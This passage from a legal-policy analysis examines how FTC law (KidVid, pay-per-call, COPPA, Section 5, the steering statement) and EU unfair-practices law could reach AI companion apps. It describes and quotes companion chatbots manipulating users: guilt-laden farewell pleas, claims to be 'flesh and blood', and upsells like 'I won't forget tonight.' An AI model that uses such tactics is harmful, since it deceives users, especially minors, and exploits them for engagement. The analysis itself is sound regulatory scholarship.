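The FTC sued the companies that ran the app stores and took the payments, not the makers of the games. A regulator could do the same with companion apps. There are hundreds of them, but most of their mobile sales presumably pass through Apple or Google. An order that made the stores obtain a parent's consent for each purchase would cover all of those sales. It would not stop a character from persuading a child to ask for the purchase.

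### The Joe Camel complaint

R.J. Reynolds advertised Camel cigarettes with a cartoon camel, and critics accused the company of using it to attract children. In 1994 a majority of the FTC's commissioners closed an investigation into the campaign. They accepted that a link between the camel and children's smoking might seem intuitive, but found that "the evidence to support that intuition is not there".

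The FTC reversed itself in 1997 and issued a complaint alleging that the campaign had caused substantial injury to children. Beales points out that the complaint rested on more than the use of a cartoon, since it followed a long investigation that included studies of how the advertising had affected the under-age market. Reynolds retired the camel that summer. In November 1998 the big tobacco companies settled with state attorneys general and agreed to stop using cartoons in their advertising. The FTC dismissed its case as moot in January 1999, before Reynolds had presented its defence.

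The Joe Camel case therefore doesn't settle whether the FTC may ban a character that attracts children to a harmful product. The 1994 decision is more useful as a warning. The studies available so far do not establish that clingy companions isolate teenagers, though many people find it obvious, and an agency that sued without the company's own records could lack the evidence it needs, like the commissioners in 1994. The way the Joe Camel case ended also suggests that state attorneys general, acting together, can sometimes get further than the FTC. Forty-two of them have already intervened in the sale of Character.AI.

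### What the FTC proposed in KidVid

KidVid, the FTC's attempt at a general rule on children's advertising, began with petitions from Action for Children's Television and two other campaign groups. The head of the Food and Drug Administration also urged the agency to act, because of the damage that sugary foods did to teeth. In April 1978 the FTC invited comments on three main measures:

1. A ban on all television advertising to audiences with a significant proportion of children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell. At first this meant children under eight.
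2. A ban on advertising the foods worst for teeth to audiences with a significant proportion of older children, aged 8 to 11.
3. A requirement that companies advertising other sugary foods to those older children pay for nutritional or health information to balance the advertisements.

The FTC also considered lesser measures, including limits on host-selling, but they received little attention.

Westen, who was in charge of the proceeding, describes it in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. The staff borrowed part of their legal theory from the policy against subliminal advertising. They reasoned that if an advertisement that gets around a viewer's mental defences is deceptive, then so is any advertisement to a child who doesn't know what an advertisement is. But the FTC relied more heavily on unfairness, as Foote and Mnookin (1980) observed in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*.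 Unfairness reached further than deception but had far fewer precedents. The choice of unfairness became important when Congress stopped the FTC from using it as a ground for regulating children's advertising.

The FTC collected more than 60,000 pages of written comments and 6,000 pages of testimony. Children saw at least 20,000 television commercials a year, about 7,000 of them for sugary products. In March 1981, the staff's final report concluded that children aged six and under could not understand or evaluate advertising's persuasive message. The evidence supported the premise of the first proposal, at least for a slightly younger group than the FTC had started with.

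The staff could not find a workable remedy. Warnings would not help children who did not understand advertising. A ban that applied when young children made up 50% of the audience, or even 30%, would have affected only one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*. Lowering the threshold to 20% would have covered 24 programmes, but up to 80% of their viewers would have been people who didn't need the protection. Most of those programmes aired on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13% of their viewing, so these children would still have seen most of the same commercials. Broadcasters added that a ban would take money from the programmes that young children watched most.

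The proposed ban on commercials for sugary foods had similar problems. Sticky foods can damage teeth more than sweet drinks do, so a rule based on tooth decay might have banned commercials for raisins and allowed them for soda. Dental researchers disagreed on how to measure the danger. The record also contained little evidence that television advertising made children eat more sugar.

### How KidVid ended

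The industries that opposed the rule raised $16 million to fight it, equal to about a quarter of the FTC's budget. They included broadcasters and makers of cereal, sweets and toys. Wheat farmers joined because sugared cereals contained wheat, and cigarette companies joined because they feared they would be next.

The most damaging attack came from the *Washington Post*, which usually supported the FTC. On March 1, 1978, it called the plan "a preposterous intervention" that would make the agency "a great national nanny". It argued that the plan protected children from their parents' weaknesses and parents from their children's nagging. Pertschuk (1981), who chaired the FTC during KidVid, thought the ridicule did more harm than sober constitutional questions would have, because it showed members of Congress that they could attack the proposal at little political risk. Techdirt's *The FTC’s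 National Nanny Returns* (2026) used "national nanny" to criticize the FTC's proposed policy statement on AI.

Advertisers also sued to remove Pertschuk from the proceeding, arguing that his public remarks showed he had already made up his mind. A federal district judge disqualified him. The appeals court reversed in December 1979, reasoning that making a rule is more like legislating than judging a case. It held that challengers must show clearly that an official has an "unalterably closed mind". Pertschuk withdrew anyway to protect the proceeding's appearance of fairness, leaving four commissioners to vote. An agency head who speaks bluntly about AI companions would probably survive a similar challenge in a rulemaking, but would be wise to say less about any company the agency might prosecute.

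Congress had meanwhile become hostile to the FTC as a whole. In the spring of 1980 it let the agency's funding lapse, and the FTC briefly closed. That May, Congress passed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act, which barred the agency from basing a KidVid rule on unfairness. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November and appointed a chairman who opposed the proceeding. In March 1981 the staff recommended ending it, and the FTC did so that October.

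### Whether the FTC could write a rule on companions

The 1980 restriction is still law, at 15 USC 57a(h) (formerly 57a(i), as Beales and Westen cite it). It bars the FTC from issuing a rule in the KidVid proceeding "or in any substantially similar proceeding" on the basis that children's advertising "constitutes an unfair act or practice". The Act does not define "substantially similar".

The restriction applies only to rules, so the FTC could still bring its unfairness cases over premium-rate calls and in-app purchases. It does not apply to rules based on deception. The words "such advertising" also limit it to children's advertising, and much of what companions do to keep children talking is not advertising in the ordinary sense.

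| Possible FTC rule for children's companions | Risk from the 1980 restriction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all advertising in the app as unfair | High | The conduct, audience and legal theory match KidVid, although the medium differs |
| Ban sales pitches by the character as unfair | Moderate | A pitch for credits is arguably advertising, but the injury could be unauthorised charges |
| Ban sponsored replies that look like ordinary advice as deceptive | Low | The restriction covers only unfairness |
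| Ban pleas when a child says goodbye, or training on retention, as unfair | Low | Neither practice is advertising on its face |
| Carry out a new statute on companions | Very low | Congress would have given the FTC separate authority |

A company could answer that a plea to stay is disguised advertising when the app earns money from each extra minute. This would be awkward to argue, because the company would have to admit that the affection is part of a sales operation. It would be stronger to argue that the companion rule repeats KidVid's reasoning. KidVid began from the premise that young children cannot understand commercial persuasion, and a companion rule that relied on the same premise would look similar even though it did not concern sugary food. The FTC would be safer relying on injuries that do not depend on that premise, such as unauthorised charges or lost sleep.

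Even if the FTC avoided the restriction, it would still have to follow a slow procedure. The 1980 Act added advance notices and regulatory analyses to the agency's rule-making, and in 1994 Congress wrote a stricter test of unfairness into law. That test, which the agency had first adopted while KidVid was under way, applies to rules as well as cases.

### The pay-per-call law

Congress regulated premium-rate calls within 15 months of the Teleline order by passing the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act of 1992. The FTC's rule under that law took effect in November 1993. Under *15 USC 5711*, a company may not direct advertisements for a pay-per-call service at children under 12 unless the service is a "bona fide educational service". Advertisements aimed mainly at people under 18 must state that callers under 18 need a parent's consent. The law also bans commercials that emit tones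 capable of dialling the number automatically.

This is an outright ban on advertising a service to young children, and the FTC adopted it only 12 years after abandoning KidVid. This time Congress had already decided on the ban, so the agency did not have to prove that the advertising was unfair. The ban was also much narrower than KidVid's most ambitious proposal, which would have covered every product advertised to a mixed audience. It applied to child-directed advertisements for one kind of service. The provision was still in the U.S. Code in November 2025.

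Nobody seems to have measured how many fewer children called. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that total revenue from 900 lines fell from an estimated $880 million in 1991 to $550 million in 1992, and that many crooked operators had left in anticipation of the rules. But those figures include adult services, and the drop came before the FTC's rule took effect.

The pay-per-call law comes close to covering some AI companions. According to an FTC guide, a pay-per-call service can provide audio entertainment or live conversation, and must charge by the call or by the minute. A companion app that sells voice calls by the minute could meet both conditions, but the law doesn't cover it unless it also uses a 900 number or another FCC-designated prefix. Anyone who adapts the law should define the service by what it sells and how it charges, not by the technology it uses.

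A modern version might ban advertising to children under 12 for any service that charges by the minute, message or credit for conversation with a simulated character. The education exception would need careful drafting, because a company could relabel its companion a tutor. The FTC's rule limits that exception to services "dedicated to" instruction or academic information. That wording should exclude a tutor that also sells outfits and asks the child to stay and chat.

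Telephone companies also had to let customers block 900 numbers, and they could not cut off a household's telephone service for refusing to pay for a 900 call. Parents could therefore protect themselves without the cooperation of the company behind the Easter Bunny line. App stores could give parents similar protection with AI companions.

### Children's privacy law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a company to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The requirement applies if the company's service is directed at children or if the company actually knows that a user is under 13. The FTC wrote the detailed rule in 1999 and had brought 11 cases under it by 2004.

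The law remains one of the agency's more active tools. Nicholls and Metrey (2025), in *Hudson Cook Enforcement Alert*, describe two settlements from September 2025. Disney agreed to pay $10 million for failing to mark some online videos as made for children, which allowed others to target advertising at the viewers. A maker of toy robots settled for $500,000 because its app had collected children's precise locations without telling their parents. A company can face civil penalties the first time it breaks a rule, but generally not the first time it breaches Section 5.

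The FTC revised the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Several affect companions:

- **Training.** A company now needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosure to train or develop AI is not integral. A companion app may therefore be able to send a child's messages to an outside model that writes the replies, but it needs another consent if the model's owner also trains on them.
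- **Voice.** Personal information now expressly includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, which matters for companions that recognise a child by voice.
- **Memory.** Companies may not keep children's data indefinitely and must have a written retention policy. A companion is supposed to remember its user, so a company could argue that it needs old conversations for as long as the account stays open. It would struggle to justify keeping them after the child has left.

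The FTC also dropped a proposal to stop companies from using certain data, collected without parental consent, to prompt children to use a service more, such as through push notifications. The companion apps' unprompted messages are an obvious example of what the proposal was meant to limit.

COPPA has two larger gaps. The first is that it protects only children under 13, and the teenagers in the 2025 survey of companion use were all 13 or older. A company that runs a general-audience app also has a reason not to find out which users are younger. If an 11-year-old tells a companion her age, her message is in the company's logs, but it is unclear whether the company "actually knows" something that only its software has processed.

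COPPA's other gap is that it regulates the collection and use of data but not the conversation itself. Once a parent consents, COPPA doesn't stop the companion from pleading with the child to stay at every goodbye. The law could still make it harder to do this effectively, since a company with less data about a child has less to train on and less to exploit.

### Whether broad theories fail and narrow ones succeed

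This history only partly supports the lesson usually drawn from it, that the FTC should leave broad social problems alone and pursue clear financial harms. Beales and Muris (2015), for example, call the 1970s "disastrous" in *FTC Consumer Protection at 100* and accuse the agency of trying to become Washington's second most powerful legislature.

| Action | Harm | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
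| Spider-Man vitamins, 1977 | Physical danger | Case | Consent order |
| KidVid, 1978–81 | Deception of young children, tooth decay | General rule | Abandoned |
| Calls to characters, 1991–92 | Unauthorised charges | Cases | Consent orders, with refunds |
| Pay-per-call law, 1992 | Unauthorised charges | Statute and rule | Still in force |
| Joe Camel, 1997–99 | Smoking | Case | Dismissed as moot |
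| COPPA, 1998 | Loss of privacy | Statute and rule | Still in force, revised in 2025 |
| In-app purchases, 2014–17 | Unauthorised charges | Cases | Refunds |

Every action over unauthorised charges succeeded, but so did the vitamin case and COPPA, neither of which was about money. COPPA is also broad, covering every commercial website and app directed at children. Unlike KidVid, it was backed by a decision of Congress. The cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because companies often settle when compliance is cheaper than a trial. Only the Amazon case produced a court ruling that the practice was unfair.

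Beales argues, more persuasively, that the FTC has succeeded against practices parents cannot prevent or control, such as charges they discover only when the bill arrives, and failed when it tried to take over decisions parents could make themselves. By 2004, he noted, parents could choose commercial-free channels or skip the commercials with a recorder. By his test, companions look worse than television did, because a parent in the next room could hear a cereal commercial, but a companion speaks to one child in private and may say something different each night. Companies will point to parental controls, and a regulator will have to show how little those controls reveal to parents.

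Others dispute the history itself. Herrine's *The Folklore of Unfairness* challenges the standard account of the FTC's overreach, and in an interview with The Capitol Forum he called Beales's version especially influential. Westen, who has his own reputation to defend, writes that the FTC ended KidVid "primarily for political reasons". The breadth of the backlash supports him, because industries unconnected to children's television had their own reasons to attack the FTC. Riegel's *The FTC in the 1980's* (1981) shows that Congress also cut the agency's powers over funeral homes, insurance, product standards and trademarks.

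Politics explains why KidVid ended when it did and why Congress went on to restrict future rules. But Westen also admits that his staff never solved the drafting problems, and a friendlier Congress would not have made *Captain Kangaroo*'s audience any easier to separate from everyone else's. Neither the politics nor the drafting problems refuted the finding that young children do not understand advertising, and others can still build on it. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *FTC Children's Advertising* holds six volumes from the hearings.

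One of KidVid's two drafting problems is easier to solve for companions. An app can treat each account differently, so a rule can protect children without changing what adults see, although the company must know or estimate which users are children. The other problem, defining what the rule covers, remains. The staff could not define foods that were bad for teeth without including raisins, and a drafter who tries to define manipulative replies will struggle to exclude many harmless ones, such as a character saying "sleep well, talk tomorrow".

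Westen's main regret is that the FTC did not propose its remedies one at a time. He thinks putting them in a single document united every industry that disliked any of them. A bill that covered advertising, credits, notifications and training at once would give app stores, advertising networks, game studios and makers of general chatbots the same reason to join forces. A bill on charges to minors would be the easiest to start with, because it could draw on three decades of cases. But it would not cover a free companion that pleads with a child not to leave, and companies would have time to prepare for the later bill that did.

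## Bringing a deception or unfairness case against a companion company

Section 5 already lets the FTC sue a company whose companion pleads with users to stay, if the agency can prove deception or unfairness. The FTC has brought both kinds of case over manipulative design in games, shops and dating apps, nearly always where users lost money. A case would be harder to bring against a free companion that takes only users' time.

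### Proving deception

The FTC explained its deception test in an October 1983 policy statement, and courts still use the test. The agency must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and that it is material. The agency doesn't have to prove that any particular consumer was deceived, as the media-reform group Free Press (2026) notes, and the company's motive is irrelevant.

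Express claims are the easiest to prove. If a character on Nastia tells a user that it is "fully flesh and blood", the investigator needs little more than a saved copy of the chat. The company may argue that the line is fiction and not a claim about its product. That defence is weaker if the character was answering a sincere question about whether it is human than if it was playing a pirate captain the user invented.

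Implied claims are harder to prove. The FTC may infer one from an advertisement alone only if the meaning is reasonably clear on its face, according to *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed 2026), published by the think tank TechFreedom. Otherwise the agency needs outside evidence, such as a copy test, in which consumers view the advertisement and report what they understood it to mean. Replika, for example, has advertised itself as "the AI companion who cares". A judge could easily treat that as puffery, an exaggeration nobody takes literally. An agency that reads it as a promise not to train the companion to keep people using it should expect to have to prove that users read it the same way.

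A survey could test what a companion app's marketing leads people to believe. It would show one group of likely users the app's real store page and another group a version without the emotional claims, then ask both groups what they think the company designed the companion to do when someone wants to leave. The difference between their answers would measure the effect of those claims.

A company can also deceive by omission, for instance by not telling users that it rewards its model for keeping them in the app. The FTC can sometimes presume what consumers believe without such a disclosure, but at other times it must produce evidence. It would probably need evidence here, since many people assume that every app is designed to hold their attention.

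If a practice targets a particular group, such as children, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. This standard could help an agency bring a case over an app sold to teenagers, and the agency might try the same argument for one advertised to lonely adults. Character.AI has displayed a notice telling users to treat what its characters say as fiction. The notice would help the company against an adult's complaint, but less if the user was twelve or the character had denied being an AI.

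The FTC presumes that a claim is **material**, or likely to affect consumers' choices, if it is express or concerns health, safety or a product's central features. It has promised "special caution" with other implied claims. The experiment in which farewell pleas kept people chatting is direct evidence that such pleas affect conduct, but it doesn't show that they are false or misleading, which a deception case also requires. A plea such as "You're leaving already?" may keep someone chatting for another half-minute without misleading them about anything.

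### Proving unfairness

When a practice involves no falsehood, the FTC can use the unfairness test that Congress wrote into 15 USC 45(n) in 1994. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The agency may consider established public policy as evidence but not as the main basis for its decision, so a widespread feeling that chatbots should not beg users to stay is not enough.

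Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health and safety. The agency does not act on trivial or speculative harm, but a small harm to many people can be substantial. "Emotional impact" will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so in a companion case the agency should look for records of spending, lost sleep, missed school or self-harm, and treat sadness as supporting evidence.

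An injury is reasonably avoidable if consumers have reason to expect it and a practical way to escape it. Users can plainly quit any companion app, so in most cases involving adults it will be difficult to prove that the injury was not reasonably avoidable. The 1980 statement recognises, however, that a seller can interfere with free choice through "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers". Its example was the promotion of fraudulent cures to cancer patients. To rely on that wording, the agency would need evidence that a particular group of users is much less able to quit, such as logs of their repeated attempts.

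On the last element, the relevant benefits are those that an order against farewell pleas would eliminate, such as a more convincing jealous character or the advertising revenue from longer visits. The company will point to the comfort its companion gives lonely people, but that comfort would remain under the order.

### The dark-pattern cases

Several recent cases show how the FTC has proved these elements against manipulative design.

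| Company | Conduct the FTC alleged | Main legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Games, payments (2022) | *Fortnite* buttons that charged players by accident; locked accounts of players who disputed charges | Unfairness | $245 million in refunds |
| Epic Games, children (2022) | Collected children's data without parental consent; live chat with strangers switched on by default | COPPA and unfairness | $275 million penalty for the COPPA violations |
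| NGL Labs (2024) | Sent teenagers fake anonymous messages, then sold hints about who had sent them | Deception and other laws | $5 million and a ban on serving under-18s |
| Match Group (2019–25) | Used messages from suspected fraudsters to sell dating subscriptions; made cancelling difficult | Deception and subscription law | $14 million |
| Amazon (2023–25) | Enrolled people in Prime without proper consent; made cancelling difficult | Subscription law and unfairness | $2.5 billion |

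The chat allegation against Epic is the best federal model for a companion case about non-financial harm. The FTC alleged that *Fortnite* matched children and teenagers with strangers while voice and text chat were on by default, and that strangers bullied and threatened some of them and exposed others to talk of suicide. Epic employees had raised concerns about the default. Epic settled, so no court decided whether the setting was unfair, but the order required the company to turn chat off by default for children and teenagers. The equivalent for companions would be an order to turn off unprompted messages and pleas to stay when a user says goodbye on minors' accounts.

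Match's conduct looks most like a companion's emotional sales pitch. Match told nonsubscribers that someone was interested in them, but they had to pay to read the message. The FTC alleged that Match had already flagged many of the senders as likely fraudsters. By Match's own count, people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of such a notice over roughly two years. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed the claims about these messages under Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. Match paid $14 million to settle the remaining claims. A companion company should find Section 230 harder to use because its own model writes the messages, although it may argue that the user who created the character is responsible for them.

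NGL sent its users fake messages such as "are you straight?" Users who paid up to $9.99 a week to learn who had sent the messages got only hints. A companion that claims to have a secret and asks for credits to reveal it would raise much the same issue.

Amazon's process for cancelling Prime, which employees called "Iliad", took customers through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) by taking billing details before disclosing the subscription's terms. Amazon settled days later for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

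ROSCA also requires a simple way to stop recurring charges. If a companion company sends a subscriber who tries to cancel back to a character who begs them to reconsider, the agency can argue that the plea is an obstacle, like Amazon's extra pages. The agency would not have to show that the plea was false or caused lasting harm. The argument is weaker if the user can ignore the character and cancel through Apple or Google.

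ROSCA can also help the FTC recover consumers' money. The FTC told the Senate in *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that for forty years it had obtained most refunds in fraud cases through Section 13(b) of its founding Act. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) does not let the agency recover consumers' money for Section 5 violations. A case that relies on Section 5 alone may therefore produce only an order to stop, unless the company agrees to pay or the FTC uses its own slower administrative proceedings. Lawyers drafting a complaint should add ROSCA or COPPA claims wherever the facts allow.

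The order also has to be precise. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order required the company to maintain reasonable data security without specifying what it had to do or stop doing. An order to "cease emotional manipulation" would be open to the same objection. A judge could more easily enforce an order that barred the company from training its AI on whether users reply after saying goodbye.

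### Action on companions so far

In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika, though such a complaint doesn't oblige the FTC to act. They alleged that Replika's advertising made misleading claims about mental-health benefits and that its design encouraged emotional dependence, partly by offering upgrades during intimate conversations. The health claims would be the easiest part to prosecute, because a company must have evidence for such claims before it makes them. The allegation about dependence would require proof of injury.

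That September the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their chatbots: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders cover safety, data handling and how the companies make money, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Character.AI is the only one of the six apps in the farewell audit whose maker received an order, so the orders don't cover PolyBuzz and Talkie, the two apps with the highest rates of manipulation.

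The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) in June that data was arriving and that he expected to publish the report sometime in 2027, although such studies usually take about five years. He wants to understand the market before suing any companies. He also hopes the companies' answers will show what consumers expect from chatbots, which would help the agency apply the deception test. Companies are an odd source for evidence of consumers' expectations, and the agency would do better to survey users as well.

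State attorneys general have moved faster. Texas began investigating in August 2025 whether Meta and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental-health tools. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general warned 13 AI companies, including the makers of Replika, Nomi and Chai, that "sycophantic and delusional" replies might break state law. Kentucky sued Character.AI under the state's consumer-protection law in January 2026.

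Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The case concerns ChatGPT, which is a general assistant, but in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) expects it to give other plaintiffs a model to follow and lawmakers a list of problems to address, even if Florida loses. Ferguson told MLex that he respected the decision to sue, but he did not promise to do the same.

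A state case has practical advantages. States can often seek penalties for a first violation, and Colorado's consumer-protection law allows up to $20,000 per violation. A state attorney general can also pursue companies the FTC left off its list.

### The FTC's statement on steering

The FTC's most relevant legal theory comes from its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was written for a very different purpose. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs of AI models". The two sitting commissioners voted on July 1, 2026 to seek comments on the statement. Its main target is Colorado's AI law, which the FTC believes could push companies to distort answers to avoid liability for discrimination.

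The argument is that AI companies advertise their systems as tools that try to give the best possible output, so consumers expect a system to pursue the objectives they set for it. A company that secretly trains the system to pursue something else is therefore likely to deceive them. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) quotes the central passage, which concerns companies that steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from what users ask for or would reasonably expect.

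The theory does not cover honest mistakes caused by the technology's limits. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its real objective, but a line in the terms of service is not enough. According to PPC Land, the disclosure must be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what people expect.

### Whether the theory covers engagement

By its own reasoning, the FTC's steering theory should cover a companion trained to delay departures. A user who types "I think I'll log off now" has stated an objective. If the company has trained its model to delay departures, the model's reply serves the company's objective at the expense of the user's. Reed Smith lists profit among the motives for steering that the FTC discusses, and the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy (2026), describes the theory as covering "ideological or other objectives".

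The exception for technical errors would probably not protect the company, even if nobody there asked for clingy replies, because it chose to reward retention. A company that trained only on star ratings would have a better argument.

The case is weakest on user expectations, because the FTC built its theory on advertisements that promise accuracy, and people don't use companion apps to look up facts. They may expect a romantic character to say it misses them, and may even want it to. An agency would have a stronger case if the app promised to support the user's wellbeing or independence while the company trained it for longer sessions. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, advises companies to check that governance documents identify competing optimisation objectives. Those documents should be among the first an investigator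 requests.

If the FTC accepted Sayyed's criticism of the proposal, the theory would be more useful against companions. The FTC's examples of improper steering concern aims such as "equity", while a footnote exempts safety refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why consumers would expect them. Sayyed argues that the principle must apply to every undisclosed objective or none, and only where the agency can prove a specific expectation and a material departure from it. He would also limit it to facts that can be checked. That would cover whether a company used retention as a training target, but not whether a character gave the best possible advice about a marriage.

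The current FTC seems unlikely to use the theory this way. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) quoted Ferguson asking for evidence of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". State attorneys general may find the theory more useful. The Florida and Texas consumer-protection statutes direct courts to look to federal interpretations of Section 5, although a mere proposal would carry little weight.

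### Objections to the statement

In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), three digital rights groups made the broadest attack, arguing that there is no neutral model from which a company could depart. A newly trained model is not much use until developers teach it to converse, which always involves choices about what makes a good answer. The groups regard those choices as protected expression and say the FTC should not rank them.

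They also object to the remedy. Normally a company that makes a false claim must stop making it. They argue that the proposal would instead require a company to rebuild its product to match the FTC's reading of how the company described it, or to publish a disclaimer about its own ideology. They accept that the agency can police billing, data practices and marketing claims.

This objection is much weaker when the hidden objective is engagement. A regulator can ask whether a company rewarded its model for longer sessions without deciding which opinions are true, and "we train this character to keep you chatting" states a fact, not a belief. But the groups' point about remedies still applies. If the deception lies in a promise, the company could stop making the promise without removing the character's pleas to keep chatting.

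The groups suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts instead, since the text already exists. This would expose any instruction to discourage users from leaving, but not the same behavior learned in training, so a disclosure rule for companions should also cover training targets.

Keith Fentonmiller complains in Techdirt that the FTC has not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. He argues that the Supreme Court considers what the agency calls steering to be editing. His example is Truthly, a chatbot that openly advertises its Catholic outlook but also says that it "tells you the truth". He says users might not know how to reconcile the two claims, so the FTC could accuse a religious chatbot of false advertising for giving religious answers. He recalls that in 2004 the agency refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so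 would have meant judging the news.

Companions can raise a similar problem, since someone who chooses a character advertised as possessive has fair warning that it will object when they leave. Fentonmiller's criticism is a good reason to begin with a case against an app that makes a specific promise and measurably does the opposite.

*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) objects to the statement's treatment of state law, arguing that a company is more likely to deceive consumers by breaking a state AI law than by obeying it. The FTC claims that federal law overrides a state law that forces a company to deceive. Even if courts accepted that claim, a state ban on farewell pleas would still stand, because it requires no deception. Sayyed adds that a company can usually comply with both federal and state law by following the state law and telling users that it does.

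The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would not be binding. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and the exception is an ordinary case about a company exaggerating what its product could do.

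### A million goodbyes

Suppose users say goodbye to a free companion a million times a month. It answers 37% of the goodbyes manipulatively, and each of those replies keeps the user for five extra minutes. The lost time is

1,000,000 × 0.37 × 5 minutes = 1,850,000 minutes,

or about 30,800 hours a month. That sounds substantial, but the five minutes is an assumption, and a generous one. In the farewell experiment, the five tactics added about 40 seconds on average, weighted by how often each appeared in the audit.

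| Extra time per manipulative reply | Total per month | For a user who says goodbye 20 times a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (assumed) | about 30,800 hours | 37 minutes |
| 40 seconds (from the experiment) | about 4,100 hours | 5 minutes |

Courts have counted lost time as injury. In *FTC v. Neovi*, a 2010 case about fraudulent cheques, a federal appeals court counted the time and trouble it took people to get their money back. The judge in the FTC's case over children's purchases on Amazon did the same for parents who had to seek refunds. But in both cases the company had first caused people to lose money. An agency that relied on lost time alone would be asking a court to go further than these decisions did.

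The company would say that five minutes a month is trivial and that users spent it talking to a character they like. The agency could respond that, in the experiment, enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. To show that five minutes matters, it would have to rely on the principle that small harms to many people can add up. It would do better to look for users with much larger losses. An average of five minutes could include a few hundred teenagers who lose an hour of sleep every school night, and the agency could use the company's logs to check.

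The agency would find it no easier to prove that users could not reasonably avoid the injury. An adult can close the app in a second, and after ten "before you go" messages knows what to expect. The agency could reply that the tactic exploits curiosity before people stop to think, and that the company varies the wording so that they don't learn to ignore it. That argument might persuade a court if the user is a child, or an adult whose logs show many failed attempts to leave, but probably not for the average user.

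The agency has the advantage on the question of benefits. Flourish shows that a companion can work without manipulative replies. If the company's own product tests showed that users were equally satisfied with a plain goodbye, the company could cite little benefit from the manipulative replies except its own revenue. But the agency must prove all three elements, and on these facts it would probably lose on the first two. I expect the case would be much stronger if the evidence concerned minors and lost sleep.

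### A plea for a paid upgrade

Now suppose the same 370,000 replies include a sales pitch: "Please don't go. If you upgrade, I won't forget tonight." If one reply in 200 leads someone to buy a $9.99 monthly subscription they would not otherwise have bought, the company makes 1,850 sales, worth about $18,500 in the first month. If the buyers stay for six months, they pay about $111,000.

The deception case depends on whether the character would really forget. If the free version stores the conversation anyway, the plea contains a false express claim about a paid feature. The FTC would presume that the claim is material and would not have to prove injury. The evidence would be the chat logs and the company's memory settings. If the free version does delete the conversation, the claim is true, and the agency would have to challenge the suggestion that the character minds forgetting. The company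 would argue that this suggestion is fiction, and that defense might well succeed if the user is an adult.

An unfairness claim is less promising than the amounts lost suggest. Courts readily accept lost money as injury, but the buyers saw a price, pressed a button to buy and received the subscription. The agency would have to show that the companion's plea left them without a free choice. If a child made the purchase on a parent's card, the parent had no choice at all, and the FTC could treat it as an unauthorised charge, a type of case it has been winning since its action over an Easter Bunny phone line for children.

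Messages that plead with users to upgrade are easier to prosecute than messages that plead with them to stay, even though the upgrade messages affect far fewer people. A company with good lawyers would correct the false claims, show the price clearly and continue pleading with users.

### European unfair-practices law

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive uses a test that suits companions better, which is whether a practice distorts a consumer's decision. A regulator need not prove substantial injury. The directive prohibits misleading practices and aggressive ones, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice.

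The decision must be "transactional", but that covers more than buying. The European Commission's 2021 guidance, which does not bind courts, includes continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. By the same reasoning, staying in a chat after trying to leave should qualify, even in a free app.

Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure. A regulator would have to argue that a companion's emotional hold gives the company such power. Regulators usually judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably observant and careful, although the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases can impair even that person's decisions. If a company could foresee that a practice would affect a group especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the regulator can judge the practice by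 its effect on an average member of that group.

Besides direct appeals to children, the directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes two that resemble companion behaviour. A trader may not tell consumers that his job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless they buy, or give the impression that they cannot leave the premises until they have signed a contract. The drafters had doorstep sellers and timeshare presentations in mind. A character that says it will be deleted unless the user subscribes comes close to breaking the first rule, but a character has no livelihood. The second rule refers to "premises", which hardly describes a chat window. A small amendment could extend both rules to simulated characters.

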